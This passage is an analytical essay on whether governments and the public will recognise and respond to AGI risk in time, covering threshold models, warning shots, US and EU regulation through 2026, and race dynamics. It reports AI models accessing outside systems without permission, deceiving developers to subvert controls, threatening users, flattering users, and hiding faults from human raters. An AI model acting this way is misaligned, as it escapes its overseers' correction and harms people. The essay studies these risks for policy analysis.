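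Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a threshold is the number of others who must speak before that person will. The person at 0 speaks first, which prompts the person at 1, then the person at 2, until all 100 have spoken. If the person at 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still speak, but the other 99 would stay silent. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as a mass movement and the second as sensible people ignoring an eccentric, even though the crowds are almost identical.

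The general rule is a short equation. If r(t) is the share of people who have acted by step t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when F(r) = r. In the first crowd, F(0) is 1%, F(1%) is 2%, and the total rises to 100%. In the second, F(1%) is still 1%, so the process stops at 1%.

Small differences can matter just as much when thresholds follow a more realistic bell curve. Granovetter kept the average threshold at 25 and varied only the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's thresholds differ. As the standard deviation increased to about 12.2, the number of people who eventually acted rose gradually to about six. Just past that point, it jumped to nearly 100. A poll that measured only people's average willingness to speak would miss this change.

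Chance can also decide whether collective action starts. Granovetter imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. About 37% of these crowds would contain nobody willing to go first, and another 14% would contain one such person but nobody willing to go second. So more than half would produce at most one actor, even though all the crowds came from the same population.

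This supports Yudkowsky's claim that agreement is hard to foresee. In the stalled crowd, an observer would see one alarmist and 99 calm people until the moment everybody spoke. But it weakens the claim that agreement will never come. If a modest piece of news moved one person's threshold from 2 back to 1, all 100 would speak. A partial signal of the kind Grace describes could therefore be enough, even if it didn't prove that AGI was imminent or persuade most people by itself.

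Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, make permanent silence look even less likely, at least in large groups. In Granovetter's model, people act exactly when enough others have acted to meet their threshold. Macy and Evtushenko let people make occasional mistakes, at an average rate of 3%, so that somebody sometimes speaks too early or falls silent again. They simulated groups of 100 with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Only a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation without mistakes, but every group did with them, within about 25 steps. Groups of 1,000 took about ten steps.

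Someone who speaks early can prompt others who would otherwise have stayed silent, and large groups contain more people who might speak early. Groups of ten remained very unpredictable even with mistakes. That is a problem for AI, because only a few people head the leading AI companies.

The model's steps have no fixed length. Twenty-five steps could take a month if people are responding to each other's posts, or a decade if they are responding to each other's laws. The model therefore gives no reason to expect people to speak up before the point of no return. It also assumes that people can see who has already acted, but a researcher who raises concerns only inside a company is much harder to see. Even if people do speak up, a warning that everyone accepts may not lead to action.

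### How the essay's predictions have fared

Yudkowsky's central prediction is that no sign will bring general agreement before AGI exists. It could be proved wrong at any time but can't be confirmed until AGI arrives, and so far it has held. AISafety.info's *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that many people once thought would show that AGI was close, including winning at Go, passing for human in conversation, creating art and driving cars. AI has now done all of these without convincing the world that AGI was about to arrive. The page suggests that a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad could serve as an alarm if everyone agreed beforehand on what it would mean. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025 and have since gone far beyond it, but there was no such agreement.

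Some of the essay's more specific predictions have done worse. Yudkowsky expected sceptics to still be saying, in the last years or months before AGI, that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, so unless AGI has already arrived, sceptics will not be able to say this just before it does. He was also wrong to think that any AI that seemed intelligent in conversation would already be AGI. AI systems met one of researchers' own criteria for alarm earlier than he expected, and many researchers adopted harder ones.

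He predicted that a Hollywood film would set off any general panic, which would have nothing to do with real progress. The nearest thing to an alarm so far has been ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. According to AISafety.info, it made the public more aware of what AI could do, and much more attention to AI safety followed. The reaction was not a panic, but it did follow a real advance.

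Yudkowsky also thought it might not become acceptable to say that AGI was ten years away until the signs were blatant and the end was very near. Many researchers now say openly that it could come much sooner, and the public warnings of September 2026 make it hard to argue that embarrassment keeps everyone quiet. He was right about this too if AGI is only a year or two away, but if it is still many years off, people began speaking openly much earlier than he expected.

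The forecast about Winograd schemas survived its two years, but not much longer. By the end of 2019, a language model had scored 90%.

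## The view that society will notice early and regulate

In November 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher at the AI forecasting organisation Epoch, argued that many of the scenarios that worried people about AI assumed what he called an inattentive humanity. In these scenarios, governments and the public either miss the danger until it is too late or do little about it. He thought the events of 2023 had shown that this assumption was wrong.

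In writing about forecasts of disaster, Stefan Schubert gave the example of a 2022 story by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn about the next few decades. In the story, somebody uses AI to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and a medical AI hacks a large computing cluster, but the public forgets such events as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Schubert found this implausible. He argued that people understand oil spills, so one spill doesn't make them expect a wave of others. Harm from a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would, he thought, frighten them much more.

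Barnett saw the same assumption in older stories about a sudden takeoff. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to build an AI clever enough to rewrite itself. Barnett agreed that nobody would rush to regulate such a project, because it would have no visible effect on the world until just before the end. But by 2023 he thought AI was very unlikely to arrive this way.

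Barnett's evidence was the reaction to language models. Within a year, President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain held an international summit, Congress held a hearing, and prominent scientists signed a statement comparing AI with other risks of extinction. Barnett stressed that AI was still fairly harmless at the time and had hardly affected the economy. He also thought the timing showed that people were reacting more to the technology than to campaigners, so they would keep reacting without being pushed. This is only partly convincing, since a campaigning group had organised the scientists' statement. But such groups had existed for years, and few people had listened to them before ChatGPT.

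Barnett gave three reasons to expect society to keep noticing and regulating AI. First, people think ahead and often take advice from well-informed experts. Second, AI will improve noticeably over years, so people can study the faults of weak systems before strong ones arrive. Third, people naturally care about not being killed by AI. The second reason is essentially Christiano's forecast of gradual progress, so anyone who expects an abrupt takeoff has much less reason to share Barnett's confidence.

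### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert made a more general version of the argument years earlier in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), which used the term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster. Karl Marx, for instance, predicted that the ruling classes would do nothing to prevent a bloody revolution. Many people also expected computers to fail when the date changed to 2000, but programmers fixed most of the faults in time.

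Schubert suggested two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. A warning describes what will happen if nobody acts, but everyone knows that somebody will act, so it may not worry them much. A flat prediction of disaster is more frightening and may therefore prevent the disaster. Predictions made for this effect can be useful even when they are too pessimistic.

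Readers answered with disasters that people had failed to prevent despite having time. The crisis that led to the First World War lasted more than a month. The crew of the Titanic had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats, and still launched many partly empty. Another reader pointed out that neither list of examples shows how common sleepwalking is. Finding out would require a representative sample of past warnings and a record of what happened after each, which would be hard to collect. Without such a sample, Schubert's argument is a reason to lower one's estimate of the danger, but it doesn't show by how much.

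In response to these comments, Schubert listed five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster comes too fast for people to react.
- It is unclear or hard to observe whether it is coming at all.
- Voters can see it, but more immediate concerns seem more important.
- Conflict or free-riding prevents cooperation.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

He tentatively gave AGI as an example of a danger that is hard to observe. AGI could also meet the other conditions, since the United States and China are rivals and nobody yet knows how to make very powerful AI reliably safe. Barnett's evidence from 2023 suggests that people can notice AI early. It is much weaker evidence that rival governments will cooperate, or that ordinary regulation will be enough if making AI safe is very hard.

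### What governments have done since 2023

Barnett named Biden's executive order as a clear sign that society was taking AI seriously. The order required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" among Trump's achievements. Barnett had expected rules to become stricter as AI improved, but this one was revoked while AI was improving, because a different party had won an election.

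California at first moved in the same direction. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. Newsom objected that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them. But a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. The text published by Counsel Stack requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks.

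By June 2026, New York and Illinois had followed with frontier safety laws, which cover the most advanced models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These laws are the best American evidence for Barnett's view, because they are binding and legislators passed them without waiting for a catastrophe. However, they are weaker than the bill that Newsom vetoed.

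The European Union went further. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, which suggests that some governments regulate a new technology without first being alarmed by it. The Act became law in 2024, and since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The delay would leave the duties on powerful models in place, which limits how much it counts against Barnett's view.

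### The fight over state laws

In the United States, Congress can override state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Fear of advanced AI played some part in the opposition. If Anyone Builds It's *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* quotes one politician who refused to vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Opponents also had many other reasons. Mantic's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* mentions amendments that would have protected state laws on child safety, deepfakes and the use of people's likenesses. The vote shows that senators wanted to keep some state AI laws, but not necessarily those that concern human survival.

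Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order against state AI rules, which the White House called inconsistent and costly. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the companies still had to comply.

The next attempt came from Congress in June 2026, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws for three years on how AI models are developed, but leave states free to regulate how people use them. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office described the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the draft. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page draft within hours, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes. One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

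Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports from the largest developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that its strictest tier would cover about five companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, explains that the sponsors still wanted to prevent a patchwork of state rules, but by replacing them with one national standard. This supports Barnett's view, because in 2025 the House had voted to block state rules without offering a national safety law in return, and a year later members of both parties were proposing one.

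Proposing a law is much easier than passing it. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September, some meant to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. That month, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* still listed the bill as waiting in committee. Even after the bill passed, officials would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The response lag would therefore include at least the time Congress takes to pass the bill, up to six months of rule-writing, and the time companies then need to comply.

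### Vetting and self-policing

The Trump administration responded when AI became visibly more dangerous. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model showed how good AI had become at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In May, a US government centre agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, called this a striking turn for a government that had promised light regulation.

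Trump planned to sign an executive order on the subject later that month, but postponed it because he feared the policy would weaken America's lead in technology. The version he signed on 2 June lets agencies examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. An earlier draft had given them 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Participation is voluntary for developers, Newsday (2026) reported.

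Much as Barnett predicted, a better model frightened a government that disliked regulation into acting within two months. But the response fell far short of his prediction, because it created no duties and focused mainly on hacking. A test of whether an AI could break into a bank might not reveal that it deceived its developers.

The White House responded similarly after several companies disclosed that their models had accessed outside computer systems without permission. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six leading companies signed a safety accord with Trump. Under it, companies are supposed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that the accord mentions possible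 future laws but creates no legal requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and told the companies to police themselves.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on the same day, Trump said AI would eclipse the Industrial Revolution. Taken literally, this is a public claim by the president that AI will be transformative in Karnofsky's sense. He gave it as a reason not to "stifle" the technology. Barnett assumed that people who saw how powerful AI was would also want to control it, but a politician who mainly sees an opportunity may want the opposite.

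### The forecast about deceptive AI

Barnett also made a checkable prediction, giving a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety regulations with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. This prediction was demanding because an AI that deceives its developers could behave well in every ordinary test. Rules that addressed such deception would show that governments understood one of the hardest parts of the problem.

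Barnett gave several examples of sensible methods. Developers might test a model in a realistic simulation, or question it after altering its internal settings, which he compared to getting it drunk. They might use a second model as a lie detector, or examine the first model's internal workings for hidden motives. They might also create many slightly different copies in the hope that one would be honest and expose the others. He didn't think any of these methods was foolproof.

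Barnett had chosen this subject after asking Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, which policies governments would never adopt. Habryka named any system of tests that would hold up against a model trying to deceive it. One reader gave Barnett a reason to take this answer seriously, pointing out that people use "deception" for an AI that lies in a board game, one that hides messages in its written reasoning, and one that behaves well only because it is being trained. Each needs a different test, and the reader thought nobody yet had the tools to catch the most dangerous kinds. If so, even a government that wants to require adequate tests can't yet do so, because those tests don't exist.

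By December 2026, American law had moved partway toward regulating advanced AI. Counsel Stack shows that SB 53's list of "critical safety incidents" includes a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls. Only specialists worried about this a few years earlier, so its inclusion in a state law supports Barnett's view. But a duty to report deception does not by itself require a company to look for it, and a company that ran poor tests would find little to report.

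The federal FRONTIER Act contains almost the same clause on deception and goes further on loss of control. California law treats losing control of a model as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured, while the federal bill counts any loss of control (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The federal bill could therefore provide a warning when a model escapes without doing harm, which is when a warning would be most useful.

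No rule so far clearly meets Barnett's description, but this is weak evidence against his forecast. If the chance of adopting one were the same in each of the eleven years from the end of 2023 to the end of 2034, the chance of seeing none in the first three years would be 78% if the overall chance is 60% (0.4^(3/11)) and 53% if it is 90% (0.1^(3/11)). Three years without a rule should therefore lower his 60–90% range to about 49–81% for the remaining eight years. The drop should be smaller still if governments are more likely to act later, as he expected.

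Other forecasters disagree about how likely such rules are. In early 2026 Mantic's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, which copies questions from a play-money prediction market, showed an 82% chance of regulations with mechanisms for uncovering AI deception before 2035, and the same chance of testing requirements for frontier models by 2028. But Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) shows that in August 2025 forecasters gave no more than a 35% chance that the federal government would mandate safety checks before 20 January 2029. Part of the gap may come from whether state laws and voluntary programmes count. Barnett wrote only of adoption "in the United States", so a strong Californian law might prove him right even if Congress never acted.

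### Whether alarm can come too early

Barnett worried less about governments ignoring AI than about their regulating it badly. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Congress passed with strong support from both parties when the internet was still new. To stop piracy, the law banned bypassing the digital locks on films and software, even by people who infringed no copyright. Critics say this discouraged research on cryptography and made computers less secure. Barnett expected rules on AI to come anyway, so he urged people worried about AI to work on the quality of those rules.

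Events in Europe give his fear some support. The Commission argued for delaying part of the AI Act because the technical standards companies needed were not ready, so legislators had set a deadline before anyone had worked out how to meet it. American governments have mostly chosen weaker rules. Newsom vetoed the stricter bill, Trump cut the testing period from 90 days to 30, and the September accord is voluntary. Hasty rules could still follow a sudden disaster, but they have not been the main problem in the United States so far.

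Another worry was that the alarm had come too soon. A 2023 "note of caution" for people working on AI risk argued that their campaign might have been too successful. It said that AI capable of threatening human survival was probably more than ten years away, while the public was hearing that the danger was urgent. By 2028, people might have seen many benefits and some ordinary harms from AI, but nothing close to extinction. They would remember the 2023 warnings as an embarrassment, and politicians who had staked their reputations on the danger would be reluctant to do so again. If the most dangerous period was only then beginning, the early alarm would have made it harder to respond.

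The author advised saying openly that nobody knows when such AI will arrive, and that the work must start now because it will take a long time. The author also wanted campaigners to cooperate with researchers who study AI's present harms, such as bias, and thought that in five years' time those researchers might well look like the ones who had been right.

Several readers replied that even if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years away, systems in 2033 would be doing impressive things and people would expect more, so warnings made in 2023 would look early but not silly. The author called this a strong counter-argument and thought it plausible or even likely. Another reader was less reassured, because impressive products can also make AI look safe. People who use a helpful assistant every day and have never seen one do serious harm may decide that the warnings were wrong.

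Three years later, the replies to the note seem to have held up better than its worry. AI has improved so much that hardly anyone could call the attention it got in 2023 premature, and several companies have reported their own models breaking into other people's systems. The note predicted a backlash in which people would be ridiculed for failed predictions, but the critics of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are attacking him for wanting to restrain a fast-moving technology. Basu describes him as a bogeyman to Trump's supporters and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down.

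Early alarm has also had a benefit that the note omits. When Obernolte and Trahan wrote their bill, they could borrow California's definition of deception almost word for word. Even a weak early law can shorten the response lag for a stronger one, because legislators can start from a tested text.

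## The view that recognition will not bring an adequate response

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that governments would respond badly to AI's dangers even after a disaster. Many people were counting on a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that could persuade people the danger is real. Soares thought Covid-19 had already tested this hope. The pandemic killed tens of millions of people, and governments did little to prevent the next one. Matthew Barnett later expected, by contrast, that people who noticed AI's dangers would respond effectively.

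### The lesson of Covid-19

In early 2021 Soares advised people worried about AI to help governments handle biological risks, as practice for AI. His test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus or other pathogen more dangerous to study it. Soares thought the Covid-19 pandemic gave governments ample reason to ban such research, although nobody has shown that it caused the pandemic. He also thought a ban should be easy, because the work is often publicly funded and only a few researchers were keen to continue it. By 2022 he thought campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". AI has far richer backers, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract, so he reasoned that governments that failed at the easier task would also fail with AI.

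He considered two replies. The first was that AI might go well with only a little help from governments, but he couldn't see why anyone would believe this. The second was that the people giving good advice in 2021 might have been too junior to be heard, and would have more influence in 20 years. He had some sympathy with this, but doubted that good advisers make much difference. The second reply also offers little reassurance to anyone who expects transformative AI sooner.

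Readers objected that one failure is weak evidence. Governments had helped to fix the computer faults expected in 2000, set up a system to track asteroids, and reacted forcefully to the attacks of 11 September 2001. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. One reader suggested that governments do better when a danger threatens decision-makers personally, when the harm is sudden, and when a response is already available.

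A defender of Soares answered that Soares had never claimed governments always fail. According to the defender, Soares thought AI was a harder problem than any that governments had solved, so a plan that relied on governments needed them to do better than ever before. If so, the disagreement is mostly about how hard AI is. Someone who thinks ordinary government competence will be enough can accept everything Soares said about Covid-19 and still be hopeful.

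One reader asked whether Soares would change his mind if somebody restricted gain-of-function research within a year. About four years later, on 20 July, the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad. President Trump had promised new rules in May 2025, but Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines passed without any. The policy does not stop privately funded research, because doing so would require a new law. It also permits most purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, which AI could help with. The US health department has asked other countries to join the effort, but there is still no global ban. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that some specialists think the American policy is a mistake and fear it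 will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

The policy shows that a government can act against risky research after a disaster, which is more than Soares had seen by 2022. But it came 76 months after the World Health Organization (WHO) called Covid-19 a pandemic. Suppose an AI accident happened 36 months before the point of no return and governments took just as long to respond:

36 − 76 = −40

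The response would come more than three years too late.

Other pandemic preparations have been mixed. The WHO answered "both yes and no" when asked in early 2026 whether the world was better prepared, according to DevelopmentAid's *World better prepared for pandemics but gains remain fragile*. Countries had adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 and strengthened international health rules, but they were still negotiating how to share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

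The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) concludes that the world is no safer from pandemics. Mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach affected poor countries, while Covid-19 vaccines took 17 months. Scientific American's *The world is more at risk of a pandemic now than before* adds that the United States has left the WHO and cut funding for infectious disease research. Soares's "approximately nothing" now looks too strong, but his broader claim that the response would be inadequate has held up fairly well.

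### Eight conditions for a useful warning shot

An analysis published in 2026, in support of a halt to building more powerful AI, tries to explain why some shocks lead to effective action and others do not. It gives eight conditions for a successful warning shot:

- It is likely to happen.
- It comes early enough for people to act on it.
- It is visceral enough to make a strong impression.
- It is sudden, so people don't get used to it in stages.
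- It is unexpected enough to make people reconsider their beliefs.
- People attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was really responsible.
- It produces a backlash against AI development instead of enthusiasm for it.
- A response is available, with a prepared policy and people in a position to argue for it.

Nobody knows where the point of no return is, so it is hard to tell whether an event would come early enough. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI (2026; not Matthew Barnett), examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability. Restraint becomes much harder once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors could find in large data centres, but running the finished model takes only a few. A model is also easy to copy, so a government could delete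 one and still be unable to prove to a rival that no copies remained.

Better methods also reduce the number of chips that training requires. By the lowest estimate Peter Barnett cites, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After six years, a model that once took 100,000 chips to train would take about 137 (100,000 ÷ 3^6), even if chips had not improved. A government that moved as slowly as it did on gain-of-function research might find that training no longer required the large data centres it planned to inspect.

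Few events will meet every condition. If an event had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the first seven, it would have only a 21% chance of meeting them all. However, there may be several events, and with three like this, the chance that at least one met all seven would be about 51%. The conditions are also uncertain, because the analysis supports them with examples and does not check them against a representative set of past disasters. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists what makes warning shots lead to effective change as an open research question.

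### An AI-assisted pandemic

A pandemic started with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and, for most people, unexpected. It is plausible because AI has already increased the number of people who could develop a dangerous pathogen. Companies' safeguards are imperfect, and companies cannot enforce them on models that people have downloaded. But the pandemic might come too late to help. A severe one could occupy governments for years while slowing AI companies much less.

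The public might also never learn that AI had helped cause a pandemic. Scientists still disagree about how Covid-19 began, and they don't know where the 1918 flu started. Even if they proved that somebody had made a virus deliberately, the virus might show no sign of AI's help.

Investigators could search AI companies' records for the attacker's conversations, but a company may delete conversations quickly unless its safety system flagged them. A system that failed to stop the attacker may well have failed to flag the conversations too. The company might also prefer to hide what it found. A careful attacker could divide the work among several accounts and models, or use a downloaded model and leave no records with any company.

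Proof that AI was involved would not guarantee a backlash. AI would probably be helping scientists fight the disease, which would give governments a reason to want better AI sooner. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a scenario in which companies argue that the danger was AI in the wrong hands, or that an attacker could trick the model only because the model wasn't clever enough. Both arguments favour building more capable AI. Governments might also respond by improving vaccines and disease monitoring, which would be worthwhile but would do nothing to control more powerful systems.

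### An attack on critical infrastructure

An AI-assisted attack on power, water or fuel supplies is easier to foresee, because hackers were attacking these systems before AI could help much. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2025, Anthropic disrupted a hacking campaign in which its own model did most of the work on its own. Hackers also used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies. A serious attack on infrastructure could therefore come soon enough to serve as a warning, unless defenders with early access to powerful models find and fix the weaknesses first.

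Whether people feel an attack depends more on how it affects daily life than on how sophisticated it is. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. They did no physical damage and never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol and bought more than they needed. The Ukrainian attacks were more sophisticated but made little lasting impression outside the security profession.

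A bigger problem is that attacks may not surprise people enough. If each attack is only slightly worse than the last, people may get used to them. They have also heard warnings about cyberattacks for years and seen such attacks in films. To change many minds, an attack would have to do exceptional damage or show that AI was far more capable than people had thought.

Investigators have a better chance of tracing AI's role in a cyberattack than in a pandemic. In the Mexican case, the speed of the code changes was a clear sign of AI use. But proof can take time. After a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it was not immediately clear whether the attackers had used AI.

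As with the pandemic, the most likely reaction to an attack is to use more AI. After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic argued that the abilities that made its model useful to attackers also made it crucial for defence. That may well be true, but the argument makes an attack a reason to keep developing AI. If a hostile government were responsible, people would probably blame that government more than the technology. The Trump administration's response to Mythos partly fits this pattern, because it left companies free to develop stronger models. According to the analysis, though, people might turn against AI if attacks continued and AI defences kept failing.

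### Who decides that an event was a warning

People can witness the same event and disagree about whether it was a warning. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People call an event that does serious harm a disaster, and they can dismiss one that does no harm as a minor bug. Somebody who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot has therefore not committed to worrying after any particular event.

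Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in 2023. Sydney threatened users, but many people found the threats funny because it could not carry them out. Microsoft patched the chatbot, and fans made songs and jokes about it. Gwern compares this amusement to adults laughing when a small child threatens to kill them. The adults can laugh because nearly all children grow up to be reasonably moral, but nobody has the same assurance about AI.

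Similarly, before many industrial accidents, a fault causes no harm, so the people running the plant conclude that it is safe to ignore, and they ignore the next one too. After the accident, investigators find a long list of warnings. Safety researchers call this habit "normalisation of deviance".

A forecasting study involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock suggests that a disaster might do little to change some people's minds. Participants who were sceptical of the danger from AI gave about a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe. They expected to raise this only to 0.25% if a series of AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did over $10 billion of damage. The more worried participants expected to lower their estimates, apparently because they thought society would respond. Some sceptics may have expected a strong response too, so their small change doesn't prove they would dismiss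 the incidents.

Gwern's argument is a good reason not to wait for an event that everyone will recognise as a warning, but it doesn't show that people will always explain warnings away. Companies' reports of break-ins by their own models led to the White House accord of September 2026, though the accord was weak. People can also agree beforehand which events will count as warnings, as Grace proposed.

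People may agree that something went wrong and still not know how to fix it. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of Apollo 1, a spacecraft that caught fire during a test in 1967, killing its three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood the craft well enough to trace the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe, and they knew that the cabin's pure oxygen had made the fire worse. Six of the next seven attempts to land on the moon succeeded. By contrast, when an AI misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until it misbehaves less often, without finding out exactly why it misbehaved.

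### Whether training hides the evidence

Retraining may also hide a problem without solving it. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that in a slow takeoff, weaker systems would show many of the faults that could make later ones dangerous, so companies would work on those faults as part of their normal business. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, replied that companies would instead train their systems to hide the faults, so the danger might never look much more obvious than it already did.

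His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to earn higher ratings. Bad answers also earn high ratings when raters can't see what is wrong with them. If a model has 100 faults, of which raters can see 80, and training removes 79 of those, raters can see only one remaining fault. The model looks almost perfect to them, but it still has the 20 faults they couldn't see.

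Shlegeris expected people to notice anyway. He thought most machine-learning researchers already agreed that Facebook's news feed was optimized for clicks in ways users disliked, largely because they had used it themselves. As people spent more time with capable AI, they would notice similar faults, and small disasters would provide further evidence. He also pointed out that seeing AI improve had already made many people more worried about it.

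Wentworth answered that Facebook had changed its feed when users complained. He argued that the faults most likely to last are those that nobody notices or that nobody connects with the feed.

Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users, partly supports each of them. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that it was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely publicised cases in which users became psychotic or killed themselves. People had noticed the fault, as Shlegeris expected, and companies had found it harder to train away than Wentworth's argument implies. But people can learn that chatbots flatter users without learning that a future AI might try to take power, and they would see no sign of that aim if the AI hid it, as Yudkowsky feared.

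### How recognition can speed up AI development

Recognising AI's importance could also make the danger worse. Szilard and Einstein's warning to Roosevelt, for instance, helped persuade the United States to build an atomic bomb.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case for AI in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027 and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He expected the American government to realise this and start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, cites him as arguing that America could not take the time for rigorous safety testing. Aschenbrenner did take safety seriously and wanted a lead large enough to leave time for it, but he saw AI's importance mainly as a reason to build AGI first.

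Events in January 2025 followed this pattern. At the White House, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a venture that planned to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. Six days later, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled OpenAI's best at much lower cost, Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry to compete harder.

Investment of this kind makes later restraint more expensive, because companies build data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and their investors lose money if governments halt that progress. Peter Barnett also expects AI companies to gain political influence, and businesses, armies and ordinary users to grow dependent on their products. A war between the United States and China would make restraint even harder, because each side would want stronger AI and negotiations would become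 nearly impossible.

Tan uses a mathematical model to explain why fear of a disaster might not slow a race. Two countries are competing to deploy AGI. The winner gets a prize worth V if the AI is safe, which has probability π. Otherwise a disaster costs each country D, whoever deployed the AI. Deployment itself costs I. If the loser gets nothing, the two expected payoffs are:

Winner: πV − (1 − π)D − I

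Loser: −(1 − π)D

Each country compares the payoff from winning with the payoff from losing. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels, and winning is better whenever V is greater than I/π.

Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, a disaster would cost each country 100, and deployment costs 10. A country without a rival would need a prize worth 37.5 to break even. A country that expects its rival to deploy anyway would need only 12.5, because it would suffer from any disaster whether or not it deployed too. If a warning shot then convinces both countries that a disaster would cost 200, the break-even point rises to 62.5 for the country without a rival but stays at 12.5 for the racing country.

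A warning shot could even speed up the race if each country thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. The worse a disaster would be, the more each would want to keep the other from deploying first.

The result depends on what people learn from the warning. If they also conclude that AGI has only a 50% chance of being safe, the racing threshold rises from 12.5 to 20, so both countries might wait longer. The result also depends on the race having already begun. Tan contrasts his model with an earlier one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which countries choose whether to race and cooperation can be stable if the harm from a disaster would exceed what a country could gain by being first. Recognition may therefore do more good if it comes before governments commit to winning.

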